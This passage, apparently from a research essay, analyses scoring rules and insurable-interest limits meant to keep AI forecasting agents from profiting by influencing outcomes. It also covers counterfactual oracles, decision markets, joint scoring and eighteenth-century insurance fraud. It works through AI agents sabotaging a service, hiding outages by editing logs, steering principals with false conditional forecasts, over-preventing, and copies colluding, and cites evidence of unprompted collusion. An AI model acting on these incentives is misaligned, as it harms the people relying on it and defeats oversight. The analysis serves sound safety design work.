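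The principal could also charge each forecaster b when the event happens, instead of paying b when it doesn't. The net exposure would be the same, and the principal would save money. Human experts might refuse such terms, and Boutilier shows how much a principal must pay to get them to take part. An employer can sometimes require a forecast, however, and a developer could similarly impose the charge on an AI agent, which cannot refuse.

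### Bonuses in training

When the reward is a training signal, nobody has to pay for it, so the cost that Shi and colleagues identified mostly disappears. The bonus can still weaken the signal for accuracy. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the rule that best rewards a forecaster for doing research when all scores must stay within fixed limits. The paper doesn't consider outcome bonuses, but adding one under the same limits can shrink the reward for research. For example, a bonus of 1 stretches the range of the Brier score from one point (−1 to 0) to two (−1 to 1), so the developer would have to halve everything to fit the old range.

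That reward is already small. Research that reveals whether a 20% risk is really 10% or 30%, each equally likely, raises the expected Brier score by 0.01. The bonus varies with the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Unless training removes this variation, it takes a great many questions to distinguish the benefit of research from noise.

One common training method removes it completely, along with the bonus. Damani and colleagues used group relative policy optimization, in which the model answers each question many times (32 in their case) and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Some answers to a question are right and others wrong, so a bonus for right answers raises their scores relative to the rest. But forecasts of the same real event all share one outcome, so they would all get the same bonus, and it would not affect which ones score above average.

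Suppose a model makes four forecasts, of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, about an outage that did not happen. Their Brier scores are −0.01, −0.04, −0.09 and −0.36, with an average of −0.125. Adding a bonus of 1 to each score also raises the average by 1, so each score is as far above or below average as before, and the bonus does not change what the model learns.

This hardly matters for past questions, since the model couldn't have influenced the outcomes. But the same arithmetic applies to live events. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at forecasting whether a service will have an outage tomorrow. In seven, it only does research and forecasts 20%. In the eighth, it has server access, causes an outage and forecasts 95%. All eight attempts are about the same real service, so the outage counts for all of them and none gets the bonus. The sabotaging attempt scores −0.0025 and the others −0.64, so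 training reinforces the sabotage. This is an inference from how the method works, and Damani and colleagues had no reason to test it, but it suggests that the bonus can fail in the kind of training where a developer would want it.

The developer could instead give each attempt its own simulated service, so only the saboteur loses the bonus. Comparing rewards across different questions might also work, but more slowly, because honest attempts that share a question with a saboteur lose the bonus too.

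### How much an agent may stake

For an agent that trades, the size of the stake matters as well as its direction. Suppose an event would cost the agent L dollars, and the agent holds contracts that pay N dollars in total if the event happens. Its net exposure is then N − L. The indemnity limit allows N to be at most L, while the insurable-interest rule requires N to be less than L.

An agent whose payout exceeds its loss won't necessarily cause the event. If it can raise the event's probability by Δp, doing so adds Δp(N − L) to its expected total. Causing the event pays only if

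Δp(N − L) > cost + detection probability × penalty

where the cost is whatever the agent gives up to do it. Suppose the agent at the payment service holds 5,000 contracts and will lose $1,500 from its account if there is an outage. It can raise the risk from 20% to 80% at a cost of $100, with a 30% chance of detection and a $5,000 penalty. The left side is 0.6 × $3,500 = $2,100 and the right side is $100 + $1,500 = $1,600. Sabotage pays, by $500.

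The principal could prevent this by improving detection or by reducing the stake. With the other numbers unchanged, the largest stake that is still safe depends heavily on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Expected cost of sabotage | Largest payout at which sabotage doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $1,666 |
| 5% | $350 | $2,083 |
| 30% | $1,600 | $4,166 |
| 50% | $2,600 | $5,833 |

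The main advantage of the $1,499 insurable-interest limit is that it is safe in every row, so the principal doesn't need to estimate what the agent could do to the service or whether anyone could trace the trades to the agent. The limits for a detection chance of 5% or more also rely on a $5,000 penalty, which an AI agent may not have the money to pay.

The effort an action takes can strongly affect whether forecasting rewards distort behaviour. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who decide each week how hard to work on a project and also trade on whether it will succeed. If hard work has a benefit or drawback of its own, within certain limits, both employees work as they would without the market and forecast honestly. If they are indifferent to how hard they work, the market can distort both their work and their forecasts. An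 AI agent may often be close to indifferent, because a harmful configuration change takes it no more effort than a harmless one.

Di and colleagues note that limits on trading can stop traders from revealing everything they know, and insurable interest is an especially severe limit for outsiders. If a security researcher's agent discovers a flaw in the payment service, it has no loss of its own to insure, so L is zero and it may not buy any outage contracts. It could still bet that the service will stay up, because that bet would leave it worse off after an outage. Prices would therefore tend to reflect good news about the service more fully than bad news.

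### What the rule assumes

The derivations assume that everyone agrees which outcome is bad. People may agree about an outage, but a company merger or a change in interest rates helps some people and hurts others. A bonus for "no merger" would give the agent a reason to obstruct one. The principal can't avoid taking sides by choosing a neutral bonus, because the exposure 2r − 1 − b is zero at only one forecast r. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain, and find a similar overpayment.

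The agent's loss must also be real and measurable. If the principal records a loss of $1,500 but the agent would lose only $500, a stake of $1,499 gives the agent a net exposure of +$999. An agent that has spent its whole balance on contracts may have nothing left to lose if they expire worthless. A deduction also matters little to an agent whose developer resets its account every week.

The agent must also have no side positions, such as more outage contracts on another exchange or a bet against the shares of the company that owns the service. A partner can create the same problem. Suppose two agents pool their rewards, both forecast an outage with near certainty, and only the one with server access is subject to the bonus. Their combined Brier scores give them an exposure of nearly +2, so a bonus of 1 still leaves them better off if the service fails. Bacon and colleagues deal with this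 by requiring both the worker's score and the combined score of worker and manager to fall with delay.

The bonus preserves honesty only if the agent cares about its average reward and not about risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of a quadratic rule that pays 75 for a forecast of 50% whatever happens, which can tempt a cautious forecaster away from an honest but riskier report. A bonus makes this worse because it widens the gap between what the forecaster receives in each outcome, and the forecaster can narrow that gap by exaggerating the risk of an outage. For example, suppose a forecaster values money logarithmically, has no other wealth and receives $1 plus its Brier score in dollars. If it believes the risk of an outage is 20%, its best report is about 30%, and a $1 bonus for no outage raises that to about 41%. The principal can correct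 for this by adjusting the payments to the forecaster's attitude to risk, if it knows what that is.

Finally, the principal must be able to tell whether the event happened.

### Hidden outages and excessive prevention

Suppose an outage has happened and the agent can hide it by editing the status page. Hiding it changes the agent's total payoff from W₁, the payoff with an outage, to W₀, the payoff without one. The agent gains W₀ − W₁, which the insurable-interest rule requires to be positive. Every agent that passes the test therefore gains from hiding the outage, before counting the effort and the risk of being caught.

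The agent's loss exists only as an entry in an account or a reward file, so the agent doesn't suffer it if the outage is never recorded. Homeowners have less to gain from hiding a loss, because a fire damages the house whether or not anyone reports it.

Under the Brier score, an agent that forecast an outage with probability r gains 1 + b − 2r by hiding it, where b is the bonus. An agent that forecast 20% would gain 0.6 without a bonus and 1.6 with a bonus of 1. An agent that forecast 90% would lose 0.8 by hiding an outage without the bonus, and might want to fake one that never happened. With the bonus, it would gain 0.2 by hiding a real one. The logarithmic score creates a much stronger incentive to hide outages. With the bonus of 4.6 that a 0.99 cap requires, an agent that forecast a 1% risk would gain 9.2 by hiding the outage.

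Bacon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can pass off an unfinished task as complete, though a worker can pretend that a finished task is unfinished. That may be reasonable for software that a manager can run, but it's less reasonable for an agent with administrator access, which may control the logs that would reveal an outage. A principal could base the bonus on evidence that the agent can't alter, such as tests run by another company. Without such evidence, the bonus could leave the principal worse off than before, because customers would suffer the outage and nobody would know to fix it.

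The bonus can also lead to too much prevention. At a 20% risk, an agent with a bonus of 1 gains 0.36 by removing the risk altogether, however it does so. It might repair the fault, but it might also block every software update or refuse new customers, which would keep the service up but seriously harm the company. The formula doesn't penalize the agent for that harm. Like the point about concealment, this is an inference from the incentives, and how far a real agent would act on them depends on its abilities and training.

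A smaller bonus would reduce the reward for hiding outages and for preventing them regardless of the consequences, but it would also bring back the reward for causing them after confidently forecasting them. A Brier-scored agent's net exposure changes by two points between a forecast of 0% and one of 100%, whatever the value of b.

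## Theory and small experiments: removing the influence instead

An outcome bonus makes the forecaster's stake in the event safer but doesn't remove it. The bonus can still distort the forecast when publishing it changes the probability. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of a run, and readers react with a drift of 0.2 (Chan's measure of how far a forecast pulls the probability towards itself). Under the plain Brier score, the forecaster's best report is 10%. Adding a bonus of 1 for no run lowers the best report to 0%, because a lower forecast also makes a run less likely, so a principal who wanted an early warning wouldn't get one. Other designs try to remove the forecaster's influence, or the profit from it.

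### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an AI that can do nothing except answer questions, which they call an oracle. They assume the worst about it, namely that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it.
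2. Usually people will. The operators first shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
3. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure". Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and pays a proper score.

The reward is therefore I × S(p, y), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from making the answer persuasive or self-fulfilling. Its best report is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast, which is 20% in the bank example.

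Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number between 0 and 25. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where nobody saw the forecast, and its error on those cases fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, if a company would earn 6 without a published forecast, the network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

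Such a forecast might mislead an investor, but it is what someone who wants a warning needs. The operator of a payment service wants to know how likely an outage is if nobody acts to prevent it. If a 70% forecast leads the operator to add servers and no outage follows, the forecast was useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about risks in general, saying that people want predictions of them to be self-defeating.

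The main drawback is that some forecasts have to be erased. If the draw erases 1% of them, a developer needs a million forecasts to get 10,000 scored ones, which is how many questions Turtel and colleagues used for training. Some of the erased forecasts will also be warnings that somebody needed. This is much less of a problem in a live training system like FutureWorld, because the developer can keep every training forecast sealed until the question resolves. But a model that can distinguish training from real use then has no reward for accuracy in real use, and stays accurate there only through habits it learned in training.

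*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids wasting answers by erasing them only in the AI's planning model. The AI works out what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people still read every answer. Because no answers are actually erased, this reasoning can't be checked against real cases, and the forecast is only as good as the AI's model of how its readers behave.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also forbid principals from putting a question to another oracle when an erasure hides the first oracle's forecast. The first oracle might expect this and forecast a world that the other oracle's answer had influenced. They limit the questions to ones that the automatic system can judge. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

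None of this stops an agent with server access from causing an outage to improve its score. The outage happens whether or not anyone reads the forecast, so an agent that faces a 20% risk, causes the outage and forecasts 100% still gains an average of 0.16 when its forecast is erased. If 1% of forecasts are erased, the average gain across all forecasts is only 0.0016, but the average reward for careful research shrinks by the same factor. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the problem by assuming that their oracle can affect the world only through its answers and cannot tamper with the system that scores it.

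They also describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes elaborate persuasion difficult, but a one-word answer can still start a bank run. They say the worst questions for such an oracle are those where an unlikely answer becomes likely once the oracle gives it.

### Questions already resolved, and flat pay

Training a model on questions that have already been resolved prevents every kind of influence during training, provided that no later information leaks in. The model might still try to influence outcomes when it forecasts live events.

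Records of past outcomes can also mislead a new model. Suppose operators added servers whenever an older model warned of an outage. The records then show many warning signs followed by no outage, and a new model trained on them may learn that those signs are harmless. An operator who trusts the new model won't add servers, and the outages will return. Boeken and colleagues prove that a developer can avoid this by training the model to forecast the outcome of each action the operator might take. These forecasts are correct, and stay correct after retraining, if earlier forecasts affected outcomes only through the operator's action and every action had some chance of following any forecast. Operators who always respond to warnings don't meet the second condition, so their records never show what happens when someone ignores a warning.

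Flat pay with audits, which restored honesty in Chan's model, also removes the reward for influence during deployment. Boeken and colleagues note that a constant payment is technically proper, since no report earns more than the honest one, and *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) makes the same point. But every report earns the same, so the forecaster has no reason to do research. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a constant reward, because every attempt scores the same.

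A flat reward therefore makes more sense after training. A developer could train a model on resolved questions, stop updating it, and then keep its live record from affecting its budget or whether it gets replaced. The audits would have to examine the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast, because penalising every 90% forecast that didn't come true would give the forecaster a stake in the outcome again. Customers may find this hard to accept, because they'd have to choose a forecaster without looking at its live record, which is probably what they most want to see.

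### Forecasts that guide a decision

Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which policymakers intervene if the forecast is above 50%, and intervening lowers the event's chance from 80% to 25%. Any forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a conditional forecast, with a separate number for each action (80% without intervention and 25% with it). Both numbers are correct whatever the policymakers decide.

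Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts reliably solve the problem only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. For the payment service, asking about the risk with and without extra servers isn't enough, because worried customers may also read the forecast and all log in at once.

Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new way to mislead. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecaster may give only one number, it gets the best expected Brier score by forecasting exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, 90% of them die, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.13. With any higher forecast, extra care would save most of them, but the expected score would be −0.41 or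 worse.

Suppose the hospital asks for a conditional forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 90% without care and 20% with it, the patients get the care and the forecaster expects a score of −0.16. If it falsely reports 95% with care, the hospital withholds the care and the forecaster expects −0.09. Nobody finds out that the 95% was false, because no patient receives the care. In Boeken and colleagues' example of two projects, the forecaster uses the same method to persuade the principal to choose the project with a 25% chance of success over the one with a 50% chance.

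In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied a principal who always takes the option with the best forecast. As Hudson describes their result, they proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster leads this principal to the best option. This is because only the forecast for the chosen option is scored, so the forecaster can make the other options look worse without lowering its score. The result doesn't apply to a rule that also rewards good outcomes, but the principal then has to specify how good each outcome is.

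Chen and colleagues keep the accuracy score but change how the principal decides. The principal chooses at random, with the best-looking option much more likely than the rest, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose the favourite project has a 95% chance of being chosen and the other has 5%. If the unlikely project is chosen, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 20. On average, each project's forecast then counts as much as if the principal were certain to try that project, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. In the two-project example, an honest forecaster expects −0.25 − 0.19 = −0.44. A forecaster who claims that the 50% project has only a 20% chance expects −0.34 − 0.19 = −0.53, so the lie now lowers the expected score.

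The drawback is that the principal must sometimes do something it believes is a mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be the uniquely best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Reducing the chance of a bad option raises the multiplier, so at 1% the worst Brier score becomes −100. The principal's possible losses grow without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses forecasts to choose between two software developers and would occasionally have to hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". In the intensive care unit, the hospital would have to withhold effective treatment at random, which would be far worse. Hudson adds that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

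*Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) turns the idea into a market with tradable contracts and describes insurance that moves the financial risk from the market's creator to a third party. The insurance does not help the people affected by the bad decisions.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues have another remedy, which avoids random decisions but needs repeated cases. The principal can estimate the part of the Brier score that makes predictable events more rewarding, −p(1 − p), and take it out. If the forecaster gives the same forecast f for n similar cases under the same action, and the event happens in a share m of them, its penalty is

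(m − f)² − m(1 − m) / (n − 1)

The penalty for an honest forecast averages zero whether the event is a coin toss or nearly certain, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the principal towards a predictable option.

The formula needs at least two cases for each action taken, so it can't score a forecast about a single election or merger. It also requires the cases to be independent, and an agent with server access can break that requirement. Suppose the agent forecasts outages at two services. It reports 50% and takes down exactly one of them. Then m = f = 0.5 and the penalty is −0.25, which is better than the zero that an honest forecaster averages. (This follows from the formula. Boeken and colleagues consider only influence that comes through the forecast.)

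### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson gets around Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two forecasters. Both give conditional forecasts for the same options, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If one of them steers the principal to a more predictable option, both scores rise by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

In the two-project example, suppose forecasters A and B both know the true chances and are honest about the 25% project. The principal believes the more favourable forecast for each project and picks the project that looks better.

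| Reported chance for the 50% project | Project chosen | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both report 50% | The 50% project | 0 | 0 |
| A reports 20%, B reports 50% | The 50% project | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| A and B both report 20% | The 25% project | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who lies alone loses 0.09. If both lie, the principal makes the worse choice, but either forecaster could gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Exaggerating the other project's chances fails too. If A claimed that the 25% project had a 60% chance, the principal would pick it and A would lose about 0.12.

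Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the principal picks its preferred option without having to put a value on each outcome or ever choose at random. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve this result, so Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

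Forecasts for the rejected options may still be wrong, because nobody scores them. A principal that wants accurate forecasts for those options too can choose at random from the options it would be willing to take.

Hudson tested the method in a toy world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal with random preferences tended to choose the actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred. Hudson deliberately made ordinary training encourage manipulation by giving the model credit for its effect on the principal's choice. The model became very accurate about the actions the principal chose. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving.

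Hudson then trained the model in competition with a copy of itself. In one version the copy was identical, and in the other it was slightly different because parts of the network had been randomly switched off. In both versions, accuracy across all actions kept improving, as did the principal's results, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

Another experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition against an identical copy removed this behavior about as well as training in which the model's forecasts had no influence, which Hudson compares to training on historical data. Competition against the slightly different version worked faster and removed more of it. So if a model has already learned to seek influence, a developer may not want to rely on resolved questions alone to correct it. The results held up when Hudson changed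 the scoring rule and the way the principal chose. They show that the mathematics holds in real training for small networks choosing among eight actions, but they don't show that it holds for language models with tools.

### What competition does not fix

The proofs require the forecasters to have the same information. Suppose A knows the projects' true chances, 50% and 25%, while B knows nothing and always reports 50%. The principal averages their forecasts, which Hudson shows is safe when both forecasters know the truth. If A is honest, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, so the principal picks the better project. A earns 0 because both forecasters reported 50% for it. If A instead reports 20% for the better project, its average falls to 35% and the principal picks the other one. A reported that project's true chance and B did not, so A earns 0.06. A again gains by steering, this time towards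 the project where it knows more than B.

Hudson leaves the case of private information open. In the toy experiments, the slightly different versions of the model disagreed about the probabilities without becoming dishonest, which is encouraging. But two versions of one network probably disagree much less than two systems with different data.

Joint scoring also increases the reward for sabotage. Suppose two forecasters honestly estimate a 20% risk of an outage, and one of them has server access. Under the plain Brier score, that forecaster gains 0.16 by either causing the outage or preventing it. If it is instead scored relative to a rival who reports 20%, it gains 0.64 by causing the outage and only 0.04 by preventing it. The reward is largest when the outcome most surprises the rival, just as a trader gains most by buying contracts cheaply and then making the event happen. The training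 method that compares each attempt with its group's average favours sabotage for much the same reason.

A forecaster who reports r₁ against a rival's r₂ has a net exposure of 2(r₁ − r₂), which can be as high as +2. Cancelling that would take an outcome bonus of 2, compared with 1 for a forecaster working alone. The problem doesn't arise in Hudson's paper because its forecasters can only make predictions.

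### Collusion between copies

Running two copies of one model seems an easy way to get forecasters with the same information, but the copies may also cooperate easily. The scores alone give them little reason to cooperate, because their rewards always add up to zero, so they can't both gain. If they agree to lie about the 50% project, either can gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement.

That protection weakens if a copy reasons that its twin will report whatever it reports. It then expects zero from every report, because if it broke the agreement to gain the 0.09, its twin would too. This leaves it with no reason either to lie or to be honest, so a small outside interest could determine what it reports. Suppose each copy gains 0.05 from another source if the principal picks the worse project. A copy that treats its twin's report as fixed still prefers to break the agreement, because 0.09 is more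 than 0.05. Copies that expect their reports to match would keep lying. If the outside gain were 0.10, even copies that treat each other's reports as fixed could keep lying.

Copies can also exploit how a developer selects models. If the developer keeps the models with the highest joint scores, one copy can lower its own score to raise the other's. On a coin toss, a copy that reports 100% has an expected score of −0.50, while an honest partner has an expected score of −0.25. The partner's expected joint score rises from 0 to 0.25, even though its forecast is no better.

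There is some evidence that language models cooperate in ways nobody asked for. *Colosseum* (2026) gave a secret channel to two agents in a group that was meant to work together, and some models showed signs of colluding without being prompted. A follow-up with 50 runs of one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, suggested that collusion could affect the agents' actions as well as their messages. The researchers call this result exploratory because they picked that model after it showed a large effect in the first 10 runs. Larger models tended to collude less in their actions. None of the agents was making forecasts under a zero-sum score, so this is only weak evidence about Hudson's scheme.

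Removing the secret channel may not be enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a principal who considers any five-bit message safe but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, so specifying one takes ten bits. If the principal gets half of the answer from each of two oracles, the combined answer may be dangerous even if each half is harmless. They recommend checking and rewarding one oracle's answer before consulting the other. That precaution isn't possible with joint scoring, because both forecasters have to wait for the same event.

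A principal could make collusion harder by pairing models from different developers. But those models would know different things, so the problem of private information would return.

### The designs compared

In the table, "publishing" means influence through people who read the forecast, "steering" means misleading the principal about its options, and "acting" means causing or preventing the event directly.

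| Design | Influence it blocks | Information lost | Cost | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Publishing and steering | The erased forecasts, and what happens once people read a forecast | Missed warnings and few scored forecasts | The forecaster can only answer questions and can't alter the scoring |
| Training on resolved questions | All kinds, during training | How live events respond to the forecaster | Filtering out later information | The model doesn't seek influence when it meets live events |
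| Flat pay with audits | Removes the reward for all kinds | Whatever extra research would have found | Skilled auditors, and no choosing by live record | Auditors can judge the work without using the outcome |
| Randomised decisions | Steering | Little in theory | Some deliberately bad decisions, and very large scores | The principal keeps its promise to randomise |
| Removing the reward for predictability | Publishing and steering | Forecasts of one-off events go unscored | Many similar cases | The cases are independent |
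| Joint scoring | Steering | Reliable forecasts for rejected options | Another forecaster, and a larger reward for sabotage | Equal information, no shared outside interest and no power to act |
| Outcome bonus | Acting to cause the bad event | Some honest warnings, if publishing changes the risk | A bonus for everyone who could cause the event, and a reward for hiding it | Agreement on which outcome is bad, no side positions and a trustworthy record |

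## Historical record: wagering policies and the law that ended them

Britain made insurable interest a general legal requirement through two statutes, one on ships that took effect in 1746 and one on lives passed in 1774. Before then, people could insure almost anything. Clark (2004), in *Insurance as an Instrument of War in the 18th Century*, reports that Londoners staked at least £200,000 at insurance offices on the outcome of the siege of Limerick in 1691. Genoa had repeatedly banned insurance on battles and sieges since 1467, and most of Europe had followed by the early seventeenth century. Parliament banned such bets on the war then under way in the early 1700s, but did not ban bets on ships or lives.

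### Policies on ships

A speculator could bet on a ship by buying a policy made "interest or no interest", which didn't require the holder to prove ownership of the ship or anything aboard. The policy was, in effect, an event contract on a shipwreck. The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1797 explains that such policies were all or nothing. A holder with no cargo could not claim for partial damage, and an insurer had to pay in full for a lost ship even if someone saved part of the goods.

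Honest merchants used these policies too, because prices varied from port to port and news travelled slowly, so an owner often couldn't say what a cargo was worth. But Nicholas Magens, an experienced insurer, warned his colleagues about selling these policies to anyone who helped run the voyage, since that person might be tempted to destroy the ship. The agent in the payment-service example is in the same position.

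Clark describes the *Royal George*, a ship insured for £60,000. A week into the voyage home from Vera Cruz, the officers agreed that they would do better if it sank. They turned back to Antigua, scuttled it offshore and went home to claim the insurance. Richard Lockwood told this story in a parliamentary debate on a bill to ban wagering policies. Clark takes it from a magazine's report of the debate and a commercial dictionary, which are weaker sources than a court record. Another member, John Barnard, replied that he had never known such a policy to cause fraud, but he was a prominent marine insurer with a business to protect.

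The merchant Peter Burrel suspected that captains of over-insured ships were leaving their naval escorts or surrendering too easily to Spanish privateers. This was a guess, and it would have been hard to prove, because a captain who surrenders too soon looks much like one who is outgunned.

The case of John McDougall, a Glasgow merchant, has better figures. He shipped about £1,000 of goods on the *Friends*, insured his own stake for £3,745 and arranged for the ship to be wrecked off Jutland. Even if he had lost all his goods, he would have been £2,745 better off, before counting premiums. McDougall had an insurable interest in his cargo, so a rule about who may hold a policy would not have stopped him. He broke the indemnity limit. He held five policies on his own stake and three more on the ship and other goods, with insurers in Glasgow, Dundee, Hull and London, which made it hard for any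 one of them to see the total. The case comes from a study Clark cites of Scottish frauds between 1751 and 1821, so it happened after Parliament had banned wagering policies on ships.

### The Marine Insurance Act 1745

The ban took effect in August 1746, although the statute carries the date 1745. It covered British ships and their cargoes, and made a policy void in any of these cases:

- The policy was made "interest or no interest".
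- The policy itself was the only proof of interest.
- The parties made it as a form of gaming or wagering.
- The policy denied the insurer the benefit of salvage.

The salvage condition helped to separate insurance from betting, because an insurer that pays an owner for a total loss can take over whatever survives, while a bettor owns no property for the insurer to take.

Parliament gave its reasons in the preamble to the 1746 Act. The Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* (2015), a review by the official body that proposes law reforms in England and Wales, quotes the preamble's complaint that great numbers of ships had been "fraudulently lost or destroyed". The preamble also mentions smuggling, ships taken by the enemy and gambling. It gives no figures. Comparing losses before and after 1746 wouldn't show much about the Act's effect, because the war ended in 1748 and enemy captures would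 have fallen anyway.

The Act did not define an interest. In *Lucena v Craufurd* (1806), Lord Eldon said that the policyholder needed a legal right in the property or under a contract about it. Mr Justice Lawrence proposed a broader test of whether the policyholder would have "benefit from its existence, prejudice from its destruction". According to the Law Commission, English courts have gradually moved towards Lawrence's view. His test, which McDougall would have passed, resembles the rule proposed for AI agents, except that it considers the policyholder's position before any insurance pays out.

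### Bets on lives

London's life insurers also let people bet on strangers. *Life insurance in the society and culture of London, 1700–75* (2009) notes that until 1774 the law placed no limits on who could insure whom, so people used life insurance both to protect their families and to gamble on other people's lives. The Law Commission mentions policies on King George II, the politician Robert Walpole, and distant relatives and acquaintances. Newspapers began printing the odds that public figures would survive, and many people believed that reading the odds hastened the deaths of those named. This would be an early performative prediction, but the Law Commission's source is an insurance handbook from 1901, which is evidence of what people later said about the period, not that the odds hastened any death.

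The betting itself is much better documented. Clark's book *Betting on Lives* draws on individual policies, company records and legal cases. A review in Reviews in History describes his evidence that even small buyers sometimes speculated. But Clark also found groups of neighbours, relatives and servants who bought and traded policies on one another, and he thinks these policies served as security for loans. The number of policyholders reached about 10,000 shortly before the financial crash of 1720.

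The review discusses gambling and fraud at length but mentions no murders of insured strangers. This is weak evidence that such murders were rare, since an eighteenth-century doctor could easily have mistaken poisoning for illness. The London policies therefore show how readily people took a financial stake in a stranger's death, but provide little evidence about whether they killed to collect.

Some insurers also disliked the trade. When wartime profits fell after 1763, underwriters at Lloyd's, then an informal market, wrote more gambling policies to make up the difference. According to Clark, a group who objected left and set up a "new Lloyd's", from which the modern market descends.

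### The Life Assurance Act 1774

Parliament extended the ban to lives eleven years after that war ended. The *Life Assurance Act 1774*, which is still in force, has only four sections:

1. Nobody may insure a life, or "any other event or events whatsoever", if the person who would benefit has no interest in it. Any such policy is void.
2. The policy must name the people who have an interest or will benefit.
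3. Nobody may recover more than the value of their interest.
4. The Act does not apply to genuine insurance on ships, goods or merchandise.

Section 1 sets the insurable-interest rule and section 3 sets the indemnity limit. Both would be hard to apply without section 2, because a court has to know whose interest to measure. Similar rules would be hard to apply to a trading account whose owner nobody can identify, for the same reason.

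The courts later decided when the interest must exist. Life insurance requires it only when the contract begins, so a lender can keep a policy on a borrower who has since repaid the debt. Marine insurance requires it when the loss occurs. The marine rule is the safer model for agents because their positions can change within minutes. An agent could pass a test for insurable interest, then sell the asset that exposed it to a loss and keep its outage contracts.

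Section 3 also shows how far a legal interest can differ from a real one. In *Hebden v West* (1863), a clerk held policies of £5,000 and £2,500 on his employer's life. He had a seven-year contract at £600 a year, worth £4,200 in all, and owed the employer £4,700 that he had been promised he need not repay while the employer lived. The court counted the job but not the promise, which was not legally binding, and so refused him the second payout. If the employer's estate had demanded the loan at once, the death could have cost the clerk as much as £8,900, more than both policies together. He may therefore have had good reason to want his employer alive, even though he was over-insured by the court's measure.

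The penalties were mostly mild. A void policy doesn't pay out. In 1904 a court held that life policies without an insurable interest were also illegal, which meant the holder could lose the premiums. In 1909 Parliament made it a crime to take out a marine policy without an insurable interest, punishable by up to six months in prison. The Law Commission found no evidence that anyone had ever been prosecuted for this.

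### Joseph Raber and the Pennsylvania policies

American courts also adopted the rule, and the first reported decision came in 1815. The rule did not stop a trade in speculative life policies in Pennsylvania around 1880, in which small mutual insurers and aid societies insured the lives of elderly people for the benefit of neighbours.

Joseph Raber was a poor man who lived in a charcoal burner's hut and depended on charity. *The Blue Eyed Six Murder and the Haunting of Moonshine Church*, an article on the popular crime site The Lineup, says that four men met in July 1878 and took out policies on his life totalling $8,000 (other accounts give $10,000). Their official reason was to provide for his care and burial. But his death would have saved them the cost of supporting him. The only loss they could insure was the cost of his burial, which would have been far less than $8,000.

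According to Executed Today, a history site, the four grew tired of waiting and hired Charles Drew and Frank Stichler to kill Raber. On December 7, 1878, the two men offered him tobacco if he would walk to a store with them. The route crossed a creek on two planks, each twelve inches wide, and he drowned there. Drew and Stichler were hanged in 1879.

The case shows that a payout can motivate people to arrange a murder, even when they need accomplices and face the death penalty. Working out how often this happened would require knowing how many speculative policies Pennsylvania's insurers sold and how many of the insured people's deaths were undetected killings. The published collections give neither number. Lewis and Bombaugh, for example, compiled *Remarkable Stratagems and Conspiracies* (1878) to record "surprising attempts" at life insurance fraud. Lewis adjusted claims for an insurer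 and Bombaugh edited an insurance journal, so they had access to striking cases but no reason to record uneventful policies.

### Warnock, Grigsby and the sale of policies

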